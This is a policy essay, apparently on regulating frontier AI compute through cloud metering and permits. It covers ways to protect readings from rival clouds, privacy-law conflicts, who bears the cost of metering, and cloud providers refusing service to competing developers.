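The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on their conduct. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose to rely on voluntary steps for now (*Actions on cloud and business software*, CMA, 2026). Both companies agreed to drop data-transfer fees for at least 180 days for British customers who switch providers, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds. The board planned to review progress after six months and to open a separate investigation into Microsoft's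 business software in May.

In ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, Mark Boost, who runs the smaller British cloud Civo, doubted that voluntary arrangements would have any real effect. The European Union regulates cloud services through the Data Act, and in 2025 the European Commission accepted commitments from Microsoft over tying its Teams software to other products. The British measures would make it cheaper to leave a cloud but do not restrict what a cloud may do with its customers' usage records.

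### Keeping readings from rivals

A regulator could limit the damage in four ways. Nobody appears to have published a measured cost for any of them in a permit system, so the last column lists the types of expense without amounts.

| Remedy | Who would still see detailed readings | Maturity | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate metering staff | The metering staff | Usable now | Salaries, separate computer systems, audits |
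| Reports of totals or threshold crossings only | The cloud | Usable now | Little beyond existing record-keeping |
| Records encrypted for the regulator | The regulator, and possibly the cloud before encryption | Software usable soon, sealed hardware only proposed | Managing keys, and new chips for the hardware version |
| Proof that a total is below a limit | Each cloud, for its own readings | Basic cryptography in use elsewhere, attested version only proposed | Development, audits and secure meters |

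Separating staff would mean that people who build models or negotiate prices could not open the metering files. The boundary is hard to maintain, because engineers need many of the same readings to find faults, planners need them to forecast demand, and senior executives oversee everyone. In at least one of the partnerships the FTC studied, employees of one company worked inside the other, and one respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. The rules would therefore have to restrict access and also forbid using metering data for any other purpose, although auditors who can check who opened a file cannot check who talked about it.

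Reporting less protects developers from leaks at the regulator, but it doesn't limit what the cloud provider itself can see. Threshold reports can also reveal more than they appear to. If the developer's 50 and 80 per cent warnings came on days 45 and 71, it used 30 per cent of its permit, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, in 26 days. Anyone who saw the two dates and the size of the permit could work out that the developer was using about 17,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. The regulator would have to keep the dates secret or publish them only after a long delay.

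Heim and colleagues suggest that clouds could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The government would then learn almost nothing about honest customers. However, the cloud would decide when to report, and it may own shares in the customer or compete with it. Occasional reports would also not provide the regular readings needed to track a permit balance.

Encryption could hide readings from the cloud as well. The metering program would encrypt each record with the regulator's public key, and the cloud would store and forward files it could not read. But the cloud runs the machine, so it could copy the readings before the program encrypts them. Running the program in a trusted execution environment would make this harder. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could encrypt the readings before they left the chip's sealed enclosure, but the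 cloud would still have its bills, power readings and network records.

The developer should also have a key, because it needs the readings to contest an overcount and to check them against its own logs at settlement. The regulator's collection of decrypted records would be an attractive target for thieves, so the regulator might split its key between two offices so that neither can open a file alone.

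A cryptographic proof could hide the numbers from the regulator while still enforcing the limit. Each cloud would "commit" to its reading, which means publishing a coded version that hides the number but prevents anyone from changing it later. One common type of commitment has the form:

C(x, r) = g^x × h^r

Here x is the reading, r is a random number that conceals it, and g and h are fixed public values. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their readings:

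C(x₁, r₁) × C(x₂, r₂) = C(x₁ + x₂, r₁ + r₂)

Suppose three clouds make cryptographic commitments to readings of 2, 1.5 and 1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer knows all three readings and the random numbers used in the commitments, so it can prove that the total is no more than 5 × 10^25 without revealing that it is 4.5 × 10^25. Each cloud would know only its own reading.

Some cryptocurrencies already use proofs of this kind to hide payment amounts. These proofs take little computing and are far simpler than zero-knowledge proofs of an entire training run. But they don't show that the readings are true. If a cloud committed to 1 × 10^25 operations when the chips had performed 2 × 10^25, the proof would still be valid. The regulator would also have to confirm that every cloud the developer used had submitted a commitment.

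### Privacy law and contracts

A count of a company's operations is not usually personal data, but know-your-customer checks collect the names of directors, owners and account holders, and sometimes identity documents and internet addresses. In the European Union, a company can process such data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU law or a member state's law. An American reporting duty would not be enough on its own, so a cloud provider might have to choose between breaking American law and breaking European law.

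Transferring the data is also a problem. Heim and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice struck down two successive agreements for moving personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. They suggest that a cloud provider could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government could then share some information with the US government. This would ease the conflict but require separate agreements and a competent regulator in each country.

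The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 drew objections because it would have made clouds verify all their foreign customers, however small. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, said it would threaten privacy and American clouds' competitiveness and do little against cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues reply that checks for frontier AI need to cover only a few customers, nearly all of them large corporations. A cloud could investigate those few thoroughly without investigating the rest.

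The reply is convincing if the threshold is high. It weakens as the regulator tries to catch developers who split a run among several clouds or accounts, because that requires lower thresholds and more names to match. The number of names could grow quickly, since the threshold in the US remote access rule equals about 760 H100s, a cluster that many ordinary companies could rent. The reply is also stronger for training than for deployment, where usage records may describe millions of individual users.

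Contracts are less of an obstacle when the law requires a report. Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers already hand over records in response to enforceable government requests and share some to prevent fraud. Voluntary sharing is riskier. A provider that told a competitor about a customer's training run might break a promise of confidentiality, and Heim and colleagues warn that it could also breach competition law. Reporting only to the regulator would be safer.

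Foreign customers may not trust that arrangement either, since a government could use the same channel to gather intelligence. Heim and colleagues note that China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services, and that the US government used its foreign surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts in 2022. A law that allowed metering data to be used only for enforcing permits would help, but only if other countries believed the government would obey it.

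### Who pays for metering

The readings are cheap to store. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, the 7 terabytes from the 60-day rental of 16,384 H100s would cost about $140 a month. The rental would cost about $71 million at $3 per accelerator-hour.

Most of the expense of metering would be fixed, since it would go on software, staff, security, legal advice and audits. No measured figure appears to exist, but the effect of size can be illustrated by assuming $2 million a year for a cloud of any size. A cloud that rented out 760 H100s all year at $3 an hour would take in about $20 million and spend 10 per cent of it on metering. One that rented out 16,384 would spend about 0.5 per cent. For Amazon's cloud business, the cost would be around 0.001 per cent of sales.

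The cost of metering could drive small clouds out of the market for large AI customers and leave developers more dependent on cloud companies that compete with them. Heim and colleagues recommend clear standards and open-source tools to keep the burden down. A regulator could also use permit fees to pay for shared metering software. Exempting small clouds would be even cheaper, but developers could then avoid metering by splitting their work among exempt providers.

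A permit system that required attestation results from Nvidia's fleet-monitoring service would also make every cloud that uses Nvidia's chips dependent on the company. The service is free, but Nvidia could start charging for it, end support for older chips or suffer a failure that left clouds unable to prove what they were running. Clouds with AMD, Google or Amazon chips would need different systems.

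The regulator could reduce this dependence by specifying what evidence it needs without requiring a particular service to supply it. It could also run its own verifier, though it would still rely on Nvidia's keys and reference values. An open-source guarantee processor would not depend on one company's secret design. But Petrie and colleagues also suggest blocking any chip that has not installed a firmware update within a set period, such as three months, and whoever controlled those updates could stop a cloud's business.

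If metering is expensive or intrusive, developers may rent computing power in countries without it. Existing clusters would probably stay where they are because moving them takes so long, but a developer could easily place its next one abroad. Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They also discuss limiting the most advanced chips to countries that adopt the same oversight. They acknowledge that restricting chips could hurt American manufacturers and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in chipmaking.

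### Refusing service to a competitor

A permit requirement would also give a cloud provider a defensible reason to turn away a rival. FTC staff raised the possibility that cloud providers might limit computing for developers other than their partners, although they stressed that any harm would depend on the alternatives available. A refusal on permit grounds is more serious during a shortage, because the developer might have to join another provider's queue for a cluster. In 2023, one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing, and some developers waited months for AI chips.

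Honest cloud providers might also be too cautious. If a provider faced a large fine for supplying a customer who lacked a valid permit, but no penalty for refusing a customer who had one, it would refuse whenever it had doubts. The regulator could correct this by deciding permit questions itself. The ledger would confirm or deny the reservation, and a provider that acted on a confirmation in good faith would not be liable if the regulator later found an error.

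Each refusal should come with a written reason, and the developer should have the right to a quick appeal to the regulator. An idle cluster of 16,384 H100s costs about $1.2 million a day at $3 per accelerator-hour, so a month-long appeal could cost the developer $35 million even if the developer won. The cloud provider should cover that loss if it had no good reason to refuse.

Clouds could still refuse competitors for commercial reasons, such as a lack of capacity, and a regulator would struggle to tell a real shortage from an excuse. The regulator could compare how long each cloud took to supply similar clusters to its own laboratory, its partners and its competitors. A pattern of delays for competitors alone would justify an investigation, but the pattern might take years to appear because there are so few frontier developers.
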